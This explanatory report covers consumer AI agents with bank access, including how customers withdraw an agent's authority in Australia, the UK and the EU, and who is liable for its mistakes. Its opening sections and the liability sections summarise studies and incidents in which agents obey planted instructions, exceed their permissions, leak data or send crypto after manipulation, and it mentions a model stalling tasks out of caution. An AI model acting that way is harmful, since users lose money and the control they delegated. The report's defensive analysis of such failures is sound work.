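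Scores vary widely between models. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 28.3% to 47.0% of attacks succeeded against three agents with no defence, averaged across the four environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions resisted every attack in *Render Before Reading* (2026), which used 130 pairs of a task and a planted goal, each with seven versions of the planted text. Of the newer models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 11.7% of runs that contained a malicious instruction, and GLM 5.3 in 24.9%. Their tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

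A model with a perfect score on a fixed set of planted texts may still fail against a real attacker, who can keep rewriting the text until something works. The score does show that an attack copied from a published list is unlikely to succeed against a well-trained model.

### Training and instructing the model

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions and to prefer less powerful tools. Yang and colleagues report that training a model to prefer less powerful tools substantially reduced its unnecessary use of powerful ones, with little loss of general ability. Caution can also delay tasks, however. With its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 often put off financial tasks when the user had left out a detail. To measure how many tasks it could complete, the researchers had to tell it that it had enough information and should not ask for more.

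A small budgeting company that rents its model may be unable to retrain it, but can change what it tells the model. In AgentDojo, such changes helped little. With no defence, one of the agents in *Kairos* followed 47.0% of the instructions planted in the data it read. Repeating the user's request after the data cut this to 44.6%, while marking the data as untrusted raised it to 49.2%. Marking the data also cut the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed during attacks from 59.8% to 54.2%.

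Instructions work better against the overuse of powerful tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Yang and colleagues' scenarios, with a label on each tool showing how much power it had. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to half, although on most models they mainly delayed it. When the researchers combined labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool, seven of the eight models completed more tasks without a powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks completed this way rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so almost half were still unfinished or completed with more power than they needed.

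### Asking the user

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped their limits in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. But unlike real people, the simulated user refused every improper proposal.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group saw only the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them and blocked 53.9%. These two groups let through 94.1% and 96.9%, respectively, of the actions the task required.

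The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked them about. When the assistant asked to read their bank transactions, 15 of 23 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on each action individually. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

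The study counts an excessive action as a failure even if the participant approved it. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance has arguably authorised it, so the results may overstate how badly the approvals worked. Participants also had no money of their own at stake. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that a customer's own rules will protect her if most of them only require the agent to ask her first.

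*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to rely on AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users cannot always control those safeguards.

### Refusing at the bank or another checkpoint

A checker outside the agent can block an action even when the model attempts it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tests a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests against rules the agent cannot read or change. In eight attack scenarios based on real incidents, models without the checker refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the checker, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models.

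Kodathala also ran part of AgentDojo's banking suite with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The checker stopped all seven requests that served the attacker, but it also stopped one legitimate payment to a new payee. Marking the data as untrusted let two attacks through. The numbers are a rough guide, because the test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks in each condition and Kodathala designed the tool. In general, a rule that refuses unfamiliar payees stops payments to thieves but also the first payment to a new landlord.

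UK banks already enforce the limits of a sweeping permission, which covers only transfers between a customer's own accounts. Maya's bank would therefore refuse a transfer to a stranger even if planted text had taken complete control of her agent. If she wants the agent only for sweeping, this protection doesn't stop it from completing any of its tasks. A shopping agent needs a wider permission, so either the bank would block fewer unauthorised payments or the agent would be unable to make some purchases.

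Purchases are also harder to check because the facts are spread across firms. The bank knows the amount of a payment but not the total in the shopping basket. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a test suite of 100 user tasks and 634 improper requests that the servers should refuse. Some of the tasks span a simulated shop and a simulated bank.

A checker at the bank cannot protect Maya's data after the bank has sent it. If planted text led her agent to include her transactions in a message to someone else, the bank would see only the earlier, ordinary request for the data. To prevent this, the provider would have to control where the agent can send information.

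### From the laboratory to a bank account

These experiments used simulated services or crypto payments, not a bank's live interface. The difference matters most for payments. Zhang and colleagues left the improper route open in their simulated workspace to see whether an agent would take it, so their 19.2% is a rate of attempts. A bank that enforces a payee and an amount would block many such attempts. The experiments are closer to real conditions for read access, because both in the experiments and in practice the agent has the data and only the provider's software limits what it does next.

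Laboratory tasks are also short. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after about five minutes, while Maya's mandate lasts six months. If an agent made one decision a day, and each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 180 days would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 84%.

But mistakes may be concentrated in certain tasks. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, and the best agent leaked in 32.5% of tasks on its first run. If every task had carried that same risk on each run, about 86% would have leaked at least once in five runs. Only 46.0% did, so some tasks leaked repeatedly and many never did. A provider can look for the risky tasks before launch, though it can't expect to find them all by running each task once.

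The clearest recorded losses from AI agents involve crypto wallets. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who manipulated the chatbot Grok into passing a transfer instruction to a bot with access to a wallet, and received tokens worth about $150,000. In another case, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and it sent tokens that its operator valued at about $450,000, reportedly by mistake. A limit on payees, enforced outside the agent, would have stopped both transfers.

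Neither loss involved open banking. Incidents that do could be hard to identify, because a bank's records don't show whether an AI agent initiated a request.

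## How can a consumer withdraw an agent's authority?

Maya can type "stop" to her agent, but that works only if the provider's software acts on the message. To be certain, she has to end the permissions the agent relies on. The agent then can't fetch more data or start another payment. Ending the permissions may not stop a payment her bank has already accepted, and it doesn't delete the statements the agent has already downloaded. The law treats new access, payments under way and data already taken separately, and Maya may have to act in several places to deal with all of them.

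### Two dashboards in Australia

The CDR Rules require both the accredited firm and the bank to give customers a dashboard, an online page where they can see and end their permissions. Under the Australian Government's March 2025 version of the Rules, the firm's dashboard must be easy to find and must show what data each consent covers, what the firm uses it for, how often the firm collects it and when the consent expires. Customers can withdraw consents there at any time, and can do the same for authorisations on the bank's dashboard.

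A customer's withdrawal on either dashboard takes effect immediately. The bank and the firm must then notify each other through their systems, so she doesn't have to cancel the same connection twice. If she phones or writes instead, the bank or firm has up to two business days to act.

Consents also expire after at most 12 months for an individual, or seven years for some business consents. The firm must remind a customer about a current consent after 90 days without contact, but she doesn't have to reply, so an agent she has forgotten can keep reading her account for the full 12 months.

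When Maya cancels at the bank, the bank's notice ends only her consent for the firm to collect her data. The firm can keep using the transactions it already has until her separate consent to that use expires or she withdraws it. The firm must tell her that she can withdraw it. If she ignores the message, the agent may keep giving her advice based on old data, even though it can no longer access her account.

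### Why Australian firms can keep de-identified data

Once an accredited firm no longer needs a customer's data for a permitted purpose, the data becomes "redundant" and the firm must delete or de-identify it. De-identifying data means changing it so that nobody can link it to the customer. The firm doesn't have to do either with data that it must keep by law or that is involved in a dispute.

Maya can choose on the firm's dashboard to have her data deleted. If she doesn't, the firm decides what happens to the data under its own published policy. She has to choose before her consent expires, and withdrawing consent makes it expire immediately. She should therefore choose deletion before she withdraws, which few customers would guess.

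In August 2024 the government published draft rules that would have made deletion the default. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right Rules*, a summary of the consultation, reports 42 submissions. Some respondents thought the change would strengthen protection, but most worried that it would harm firms' business models and product development, and so make firms less likely to choose the CDR over other ways of sharing data. Respondents also said it was out of step with privacy laws around the world. The government left the change out of the final rules.

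The comparison with other ways of sharing data is the best of these arguments. A firm that scrapes bank pages faces only general privacy law, which also lets it de-identify old data, so a stricter CDR would give firms one more reason to scrape. The argument about product development is weaker for bank data. Few people share the same rent, employer and gym, so a list of transactions can identify someone even without a name. Making the data anonymous means removing a lot of detail, which leaves it less useful for developing products. Firms that receive data also had an interest in keeping it.

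An AI company could also use old transactions as training data. If Maya says nothing, a firm may keep a de-identified version of her spending data after she leaves, provided it de-identifies the data properly.

### Reconfirming and cancelling in the UK

UK banks and third parties have dashboards too. Under Open Banking guidelines, third parties should list each bank, the type of account and the date by which the customer must reconfirm consent. Some customers like a countdown, but most find an expiry date clearer, according to the guidelines.

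If Maya cancels with the third party, it must delete the permission at her bank before confirming the cancellation to her. If she cancels at the bank, the bank stops the third party's access, but her contract with the third party continues. A paid agent could therefore keep charging her a monthly fee even though it can no longer access her account.

Yapily, which sells open banking connections, says that since the FCA's 2021 rule change, third parties have had to get customers to reconfirm their consent every 90 days. If a customer doesn't reconfirm, the third party must stop fetching data when the customer isn't present. Maya gave her permission on 10 March, so her first deadline is 8 June.

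This protects better against a forgotten agent than Australia's reminder does, because access ends if the consumer doesn't respond. But the firm asking the consumer to renew access is the one that wants to keep it. An agent that can operate Maya's apps might even renew its own permission for her. A careful provider would block its agent from doing so.

The 90-day rule covers only data. Maya's recurring-payment permission is separate and lasts until 9 September unless she cancels it. If she ignored the request on 8 June, her agent would lose access to her transaction data but could still move up to £500 a month. In that case, the provider should suspend payments too, and Maya should check that she has ended both permissions.

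### When it is too late to stop a payment

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a customer can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time. Any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. Regulation 83 sets the cut-off for an individual payment:

- The customer can't recall an order once her bank has received it.
- If she uses a payment initiation firm, the cut-off is when she gives the firm consent to initiate the payment.
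- If the order is for a future date, she can cancel it until the end of the business day before.

After the cut-off, she needs the agreement of the bank and, in some cases, of whoever is due to receive the money.

The sensible reading of the two rules is that Maya can stop every transfer her agent hasn't yet sent. The rule on payment initiation firms could suggest that she lost this right in March, when she approved the whole permission. But the rule on series would do little for customers with recurring-payment permissions if they couldn't stop future transfers.

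Weekends shorten the time she has to cancel. To stop a payment dated Monday 20 July, she has to act by the end of Friday 17 July. If she notices the mistake on Saturday, she needs the bank's help. An agent works at weekends, so a payment it schedules on Saturday for Monday has no cooling-off period.

### Erasing data in the UK and the EU

Under UK and EU payments law, a third party loses its reason for storing account data when the customer ends the service. Article 17 of the GDPR also gives people a right to erasure when a company no longer needs their data, or when they withdraw their GDPR consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it.

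The company must act without undue delay and respond to a request within a month, or within three months in complicated cases. Under Article 19, it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can keep data that the law requires it to keep, such as certain payment records, and data it needs for legal claims. Withdrawal doesn't make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful.

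A company should delete data that it no longer needs even if nobody asks. But the one-month deadline starts when the company receives a request, so Maya should request deletion as well as cancel the connection. If she is leaving because the agent made a mistake, she should first download its record of what it did, since erasure could destroy her evidence.

### The EU's planned dashboard

The current EU directive doesn't require banks to provide a dashboard, though some do. The planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would require one. Under the Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), a bank would have to show the customer each third party with continuing access, the account, the purpose, the types of data, how long the consent lasts and when the third party accessed the data. The customer could end one firm's access or all firms'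 access for free at any time. Withdrawn and expired consents would stay on the record for two years.

The access dates would be particularly useful with an agent, because a customer could see that it had read her account every night for a month when she thought it had finished. The stated purpose is less reliable, because the third party supplies it and the bank may not verify the customer's consent. The dashboard would also name the licensed firm, so a customer who knows her assistant only by its brand might not recognise the entry.

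As with Australia's authorisation screen, the bank must not use language that discourages customers from using third parties. It also must not prompt them to withdraw a consent.

After a withdrawal, the third party must stop accessing and using the data. It must also delete what it received, unless the customer explicitly chooses to let it keep the data. This is stricter than the Australian rule because the customer doesn't have to ask for deletion. However, the third party must wait at least 48 hours before deleting, during which the customer can restore access. The delay helps customers who cancel by mistake, but it is less welcome to those who cancel because their agent is leaking their data.

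The PSR would also change how data access is renewed. At present, an EU bank must repeat strong customer authentication (SCA) at least every 180 days. Under the PSR, the bank would require SCA only the first time, unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The third party would take over the 180-day check, but would have to do it only when the customer "accesses the payment account information". Read literally, this wording might not require a check when an agent works in the background for a customer who never opens the app. The UK's 90-day rule is clearer because it specifically covers access while the customer is away.

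The EU's cut-offs for recalling a payment are much the same as the UK's. The PSR would also require banks' interfaces to let payment firms cancel standing orders and future-dated payments as well as set them up. When a customer left, an agent's provider could then cancel the payments it had scheduled for them.

The spending limits that banks would have to offer could also give customers a crude way to restrict an agent in an emergency. By default, a limit raised remotely would take effect after four hours, but the delay doesn't apply to lowering one. A customer who couldn't work out which permission her agent was using could cut her transfer limit to a few euros, and the bank would have to refuse any larger transfer.

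None of this applies yet. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December and that the final vote is scheduled for 14 December. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months after that. If it is published in January 2027, customers will have the dashboard in late 2028.

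### Why a cancelled token can still work

When a consumer uses a legal right to withdraw at any time, how soon access stops depends on how the bank's computers check tokens. Some banks' interfaces check each request against a live record of permissions, so if Maya cancels, the next request fails even if the token hasn't expired. Other systems use tokens that carry all the necessary information. The interface checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued it, so it may keep accepting a cancelled token until the token expires.

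Short-lived access tokens limit how long an agent can keep using a customer's data after the customer cancels. If a customer cancels at a random moment, a one-hour token has on average 30 minutes left, while a ten-minute token has five. Australia's data standards require banks' access tokens to expire within ten minutes. Shorter lifetimes increase traffic, since an agent running continuously would need 144 new tokens a day instead of 24.

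The bank also has to cancel the refresh token, or the agent would regain access within seconds. In 2013, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for revoking OAuth tokens. An app tells the issuer that it no longer needs a token, and the issuer cancels it. If that token is a refresh token, the issuer should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same permission, provided its system can do so.

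Cancelling at the bank also doesn't revoke tokens that the bank didn't issue. If Maya uses a general assistant connected through a licensed firm, the assistant has its own token for the firm's server. The firm can no longer fetch her transactions, but it may have stored last month's, and the assistant can still request those. She has to disconnect the assistant as well.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others that a user's session or credential is no longer valid, so that they can cut off access themselves. This works only between systems that have agreed to exchange such messages. The UK's open banking standard has a narrower version, which lets a bank notify a third party when a customer revokes access.

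South's OpenID paper argues that when an owner retires an agent or suspects that someone has compromised it, revoking its current credentials is not enough, and a signal should delete its identity from every system it could reach. This is realistic inside a company, where an IT department keeps a central directory of accounts, but Maya has no IT department. If her agent has connected to four banks, an energy company and two shops, its provider may hold the only complete list of those connections, and she may no longer trust that provider.

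### Helpers, memory and unfinished work

An agent that has passed work to helpers is harder to stop. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the main agent's token doesn't automatically cancel a token that a helper obtained from it. Each system's designers decide whether to link the two. The safest choice is to give helpers tokens that last only a minute or so and require them to request new ones, so that a helper stops soon after the main agent does.

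This problem is smaller in open banking, where banks accept tokens only from the licensed firm. A helper there usually receives copies of the data rather than a token, and revoking a token doesn't delete those copies. The provider has to know which helpers have copies and tell them to delete the data. In Australia, an accredited firm's contract with a CDR representative must let the firm order the representative to delete data, make its suppliers do the same, and hand over the deletion records.

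Besides the June statements, the agent's own memory may hold conversations about Maya's spending, backup copies, and a note such as "usually has £300 spare after rent". Australian law clearly covers the note, because a customer's choice of deletion extends to data that the firm derived from her bank data. The PSR's duty covers "the data received" through the consent, which doesn't obviously include a note that the agent wrote itself. The GDPR does cover the note, because it is personal data about her. If the provider has trained a model on her transactions, it can't simply delete them from the model, so the practical safeguard is to keep customers' bank data out of training.

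Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause problems. South's paper notes that long tasks can continue after the tokens they started with expire. Suppose Maya's agent has applied for a savings account whose bonus rate depends on a deposit within 14 days. If she cancels its payment permission on day three, the account will exist but the deposit won't arrive. She would need a list of unfinished tasks when she cancels. A provider could easily supply one, but none of the cancellation rules in the three regimes requires it.

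Cancelling an agent's permission stops any transfer the agent has planned but not yet sent, because the bank will refuse the order when it arrives. It may not stop a future-dated order that the bank already has. In the UK, a customer usually has to cancel a standing order at the bank, even if a third party set it up.

### Maya cancels at 09:00

At 09:00 on Tuesday 14 July, Maya uses her bank's app to end the agent's access to her data and any payment permission she has given it. The agent's access token expires at 10:00. The agent has planned a £150 transfer to her savings for 09:30, and the bank already has another transfer scheduled for 15 July. A helper agent, run by one of the provider's suppliers, holds her June statements. This example assumes that the provider is also the licensed firm. The table shows what happens under the law now in force.

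| | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank data | Stops at 09:00, under rule 4.25 of the CDR Rules | Stops at 09:00; regulation 70 bars access without her consent | Stops at 09:00 if her bank offers a way to block the firm; otherwise when she withdraws consent from the firm, under Article 67 of PSD2 |
| Token that expires at 10:00 | Not a bank token, since those last ten minutes at most; a token for the provider's own server still works | Useless once the bank has ended the permission | May work until 10:00 if the bank checks only the signature and expiry, but using it without her consent is unlawful |
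| Transfer planned for 09:30 | Outside the CDR; goes ahead through PayTo unless she cancels that agreement too | Bank must refuse it, under regulation 67 | Can't normally go ahead without her approval |
| Transfer dated 15 July | Depends on the payment system's rules and her bank's terms | She can cancel it until the end of 14 July, under regulation 83 | She can cancel it until the end of 14 July, under Article 80 of PSD2 |
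| Provider's copy of her data | Provider can use it until her consent to use ends, then must delete or de-identify it, under privacy safeguard 12 | Erasure without undue delay, and a response by 14 August if she asks that day, under Articles 12 and 17 of the UK GDPR | The same, under the EU GDPR |
| Helper's June statements | If she has chosen deletion, provider must direct the helper to delete them once they are redundant | Provider must have the helper delete or return them when the service ends, under Article 28 | The same |

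New access stops within the hour almost everywhere, but the June statements could remain on the helper's servers for weeks. In Australia they could remain for months, because cancelling at the bank doesn't end the provider's permission to use them. Maya has to go to the provider's dashboard, choose deletion and then withdraw her consent for the provider to use the data.

The bank's dashboard doesn't show Maya the helper. If the helper were an independent company that decided for itself how to use her data, rather than a supplier, the provider would still have to tell it about an erasure request in the UK and the EU. But Maya might also have to send it her own request, and she would first need to find out its name. The GDPR gives her a right to ask the provider who has received her data.

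If the agent had sent the £150 transfer at 08:59, her bank would have received the order before she cancelled, and she would have lost the right to recall it. In practice, the money would already have arrived, because UK bank transfers usually take only seconds. She could move it back herself because it went to her own savings, but if a shopping agent had paid an airline, she would need a refund from the airline.

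If the PSR already applied in Munich and a customer cancelled access on her bank's dashboard at 09:00 on 14 July, the provider would immediately lose the right to use her data. She could restore access until 09:00 on 16 July, after which the provider would have to delete its copy without undue delay. This duty wouldn't bind the helper directly because it is not a payment firm, so deleting the June statements from its servers would still depend on the GDPR and the provider's contract.

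## Who is liable when an agent goes wrong?

Cancelling an agent's permissions stops further damage but doesn't get Maya's money back. Who pays depends mostly on whether she authorised what the agent did. If she didn't authorise a payment, her bank must usually refund it within a day or so. If the agent stayed within her limits but chose badly, she can't claim against the agent itself, so she has to claim against the company that runs it and show that the company was careless.

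### Agent or tool?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Suppose Maya asks her brother to buy her a used car for no more than £3,000. If he agrees to pay £2,800, she owes the seller that amount. If he agrees to pay £4,000, he has exceeded his authority, and the seller can normally sue him for wrongly presenting himself as able to commit her. Maya might still have to pay if she had told the seller that her brother could agree to any price, because English law lets a seller rely on the authority she appeared to give him. She could then recover the extra from him.

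Software doesn't fit this arrangement because it has no legal personality, so it can't own money or be sued. In a July 2026 speech at London's Mansion House, *Growth and regulation*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey asked whether an AI agent is "more a tool of the principal" than an agent in the strict sense, which would leave the principal liable for everything it does. He worried that agents learn from experience and can pick up bad habits, such as lying. If principals are liable for all of this, they may have to restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation.

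Earlier that day, Bailey had told MPs he thought the principal is normally liable when the agent isn't a legal person, but he stressed that he isn't a lawyer and that the point has hardly been tested in AI cases (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The MP had asked about a financial institution that uses an agent, not about a customer who uses one. Bailey wrote to the committee on the subject three days later, in *Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England to the Chair* (2026), so his spoken answer may not be his final view.

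The case for treating an agent as a tool starts with earlier rulings on automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. Singapore's highest court treated the programs as machines that carried out their programmers' instructions, and ruled that the platform was bound by the trades.

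A tool rule is also simple. A seller knows that somebody will pay, and the rule gives the person who benefits from the agent a reason to choose a good one and set tight limits. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog, similarly argues that whoever deploys an agent keeps legal responsibility for what it does.

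But it isn't obvious who "deploys" a consumer's agent. In both court cases, the losing company ran the software that went wrong. Maya didn't build her agent, can't inspect it and may not hear when its provider replaces the underlying model. The Singapore judges also relied on the programs always giving the same output for the same input, which let the court look at what the programmer knew and intended. Nobody can trace an AI model's choice of savings account to a programmer's intention in this way.

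The case for applying agency law is that it was made for situations where one person uses discretion on another's behalf. Under agency law, the question is how much authority the principal gave, which is what a mandate records. Someone who hires another person to use judgement doesn't accept responsibility for everything that person might do. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, draws the same distinction: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

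Agency law can also protect the principal against a seller who knew the agent's limits. Suppose a shopping agent shows a merchant Maya's signed mandate, with a maximum of £60, and the merchant sells it a £75 ticket. If the agent were human, the merchant couldn't hold Maya to the purchase, because it could see that the agent lacked authority. Under a strict tool rule, she would be treated as if she had clicked "buy" herself. Agency law works less well when the seller couldn't see the limit, because software can't be made to pay as a human agent can.

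Much of this puzzle goes away if Maya's agent is the company that runs the AI. The company is a legal person and has contracted to do things for her. On this view, the AI is the company's tool, much as trading software is a fund manager's tool. The argument is strongest for a licensed firm that sends payments for her and weakest for a browser agent on her own computer, which looks like a tool that she operates.

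No UK, EU or Australian court has settled who is liable when an AI agent goes wrong, and a provider's terms may say that it only supplies software. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the UK law firm Ashfords, warns that each company in the chain may call itself a technical intermediary, which can leave the customer with contracts that each place responsibility on someone else.

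Consumer law limits how far a provider's terms can exclude its liability. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't contract out of this. Australia has a similar guarantee of due care and skill, and EU countries must require digital services to match their description and suit their purpose. The UK and Australian duties don't guarantee good results, so if a provider tested its agent thoroughly and enforced the agent's limits in code, the agent could still make a costly mistake without the provider breaching them.

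### When the bank must refund a payment

Payments law in the UK and the EU avoids most of this argument by making liability depend on whether the customer consented to the payment. Under regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a UK bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem, and restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment. It can take longer only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds in writing to the authorities.

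If a payment initiation firm sent the payment, the bank still refunds the customer first. The bank can then demand immediate compensation from the firm if the firm was liable. Maya therefore doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake before she gets her money back.

She must also use her card, app or other payment instrument as her bank's terms require and take reasonable steps to keep her security details safe. Regulation 74 requires her to tell the bank about an unauthorised or incorrect payment without undue delay once she knows about it, and no later than 13 months after it left her account. Someone who lets an agent run for six months without reading its log could fail to notice such a payment.

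Under regulation 77 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the bank can ask the customer to bear up to £35 of the loss when someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. The EU's equivalent limit is €50. An agent that Maya appointed but that broke its limits doesn't naturally fit any of those descriptions, so she would probably pay nothing.

Maya bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence. Gross negligence means far more than ordinary carelessness. The EU directive's example is keeping a card's code beside the card, where other people can easily find it. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed AI company is just as careless. Maya could answer that the company was well known and that millions of people do the same. Neither side has a clear precedent on AI agents.

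These duties concern the payment instrument and her security details, so choosing a poor agent or giving it a vague goal isn't gross negligence under this rule. But a vague goal still harms her, because more of the agent's payments will count as authorised.

Some exceptions protect even a grossly negligent customer, as long as she wasn't fraudulent. In the UK, she isn't liable for losses that occur after she reports the problem, or where the law required strong customer authentication (SCA) and her bank didn't ask for it. She also isn't liable if someone used the payment instrument for a distance contract, which covers most online shopping but not financial services. She could therefore owe nothing for a shopping agent's unauthorised purchase but still bear a large loss from an unauthorised investment.

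The EU's rule on authentication is more generous to customers than the UK's. Under Article 74 of PSD2, a customer who wasn't fraudulent bears no loss if her bank didn't require strong customer authentication (SCA), even if an exemption allowed the bank to skip it. In the UK, she gets this protection only if the law required SCA. A Munich bank that skips SCA because an agent's payment looks low-risk therefore takes on that risk itself, while a London bank has more room to argue that the customer should bear the loss.

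### Who has to prove what

If Maya denies authorising a payment, her bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service. Under regulation 75 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the bank's record that someone used her credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. This rule is particularly useful to her when an agent had her login.

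A payment initiation firm has to prove the same things "within its sphere of competence". If the licensed firm runs the agent itself, a bad decision by the model might count as a deficiency linked to its service. But if a separate AI company's assistant sends the licensed firm a faulty instruction and the firm passes it on correctly, the firm can say that its own part worked. Maya's bank, having refunded her, might then be unable to recover the money from the firm, and it probably has no contract with the AI company.

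Consumers, charities and very small businesses can rely on these rules whatever their contract says. A larger company can agree with its bank to drop several of them, including those on proof and on the customer's share of the loss. A company that plans to let an agent pay its suppliers should check whether it has already agreed to drop any of them.

All of these protections depend on whether the payment was authorised. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees this as the main difficulty with AI agents, because nobody can allocate liability until they know whether the agent exceeded its authority (*‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury*, Pinsent Masons, 2026).

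Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators could split the test in two. If a user gives an agent a budget of £100 a month, the first question would be whether she really granted that budget. The second would be whether each purchase was within it, and the company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility for the result. This would work well for a £101 purchase but do little for a £40 purchase of something she didn't want, unless the "parameters" included what the money was for.

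### What the EU's new regulation would change

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) keeps the division between authorised and unauthorised payments but moves more fraud losses to payment firms. Arthur Cox reports that it strengthens firms' duty to monitor transactions and links refunds to failures to do so. A bank that missed an agent sending ten unusual payments in a minute could therefore have to refund the customer, even if the customer's permission technically covered the payments.

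The European Parliament's summary of the deal goes further. When a fraudster initiates or changes a transaction, the law will treat it as unauthorised, and the payment firm will owe the full amount. Customers will also get refunds when a criminal impersonates their bank and tricks them into paying. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human victims in mind, but "changes a transaction" could describe a criminal who hides new bank details in a document that an agent reads. That is a good argument for the customer, though a bank would reply that the fraudster changed only the agent's decision and that the transaction went through exactly as the agent sent it.

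### Why the UK's scam refunds don't quite fit

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm can deduct an excess of up to £100. These rules are the closest UK law comes to refunding payments that customers authorised but regret, so they are an obvious model for agents' mistakes.

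RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a UK defence and security institute, tests the reimbursement rules on an invented case. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The business qualifies for reimbursement in principle, but the rules apply when criminals "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this criminal manipulated only software.

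The refund for unauthorised payments doesn't clearly apply either, because the business gave the agent power to pay invoices. RUSI sensibly suggests looking at how much authority the business delegated. Authority to pay existing suppliers using bank details the owner has checked is different from authority to decide whom to pay.

The tool theory usually counts against the customer, but it would help her here. If an agent is only her tool, a criminal who deceives the agent deceives her. English criminal law has taken a similar step. Prosecutors had long struggled with the idea that nobody can deceive a machine, and in the Fraud Act 2006 Parliament provided that a person can make a false representation to a system or device. A regulator could add one sentence to the reimbursement rules with the same effect.

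Even then, reimbursement would cover only fraud, not mistakes such as misjudging Maya's rent or paying a genuine seller for the wrong product. It also excludes transfers to accounts the customer controls, such as those a sweeping agent makes. The banks pay, although the company that built an agent is best able to stop it following instructions in hidden text. Pinsent Masons expects the regime will need to be extended to manipulated agents, and says regulators will have to decide whether a developer should pay when the weakness was in its software.

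### Australia's code and the section 56GC shield

Australia has no equivalent of the UK's refund regulations. Protection comes mainly from the ePayments Code, a voluntary code that the financial services regulator administers. Most banks have signed up and must therefore include the Code's protections in their customer contracts. These banks generally bear the loss from an unauthorised transaction unless they can prove that the customer contributed to it, for example by sharing a passcode. The customer can then be liable for losses that occurred before reporting the problem. In some cases where nobody can show what happened, the customer's share is capped at A$150.

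The refund rules in Australia's ePayments Code don't apply to a transaction by someone who acts with the user's knowledge and consent. Whether they apply to an AI agent's transactions depends on what the user must have consented to. If letting the agent use the account is enough, the user bears the loss from nearly everything it does. If the user must have consented to the particular transaction, a payment outside the user's limits is unauthorised. The second reading is fairer and closer to the UK's approach, but the drafters were thinking of people such as a spouse who borrows a card.

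Section 56GC of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 protects a firm from civil and criminal liability for sharing data under the Consumer Data Right (CDR), if it does so in good faith and follows the scheme's rules. The firm has to point to evidence that it complied. Without this protection, a bank that sent Maya's transactions to her agent's provider might worry about breaching its duty of confidentiality to her. If the provider then misused the data, she couldn't sue the bank for having shared it correctly. A bank that sent the data to the wrong firm wouldn't be protected.

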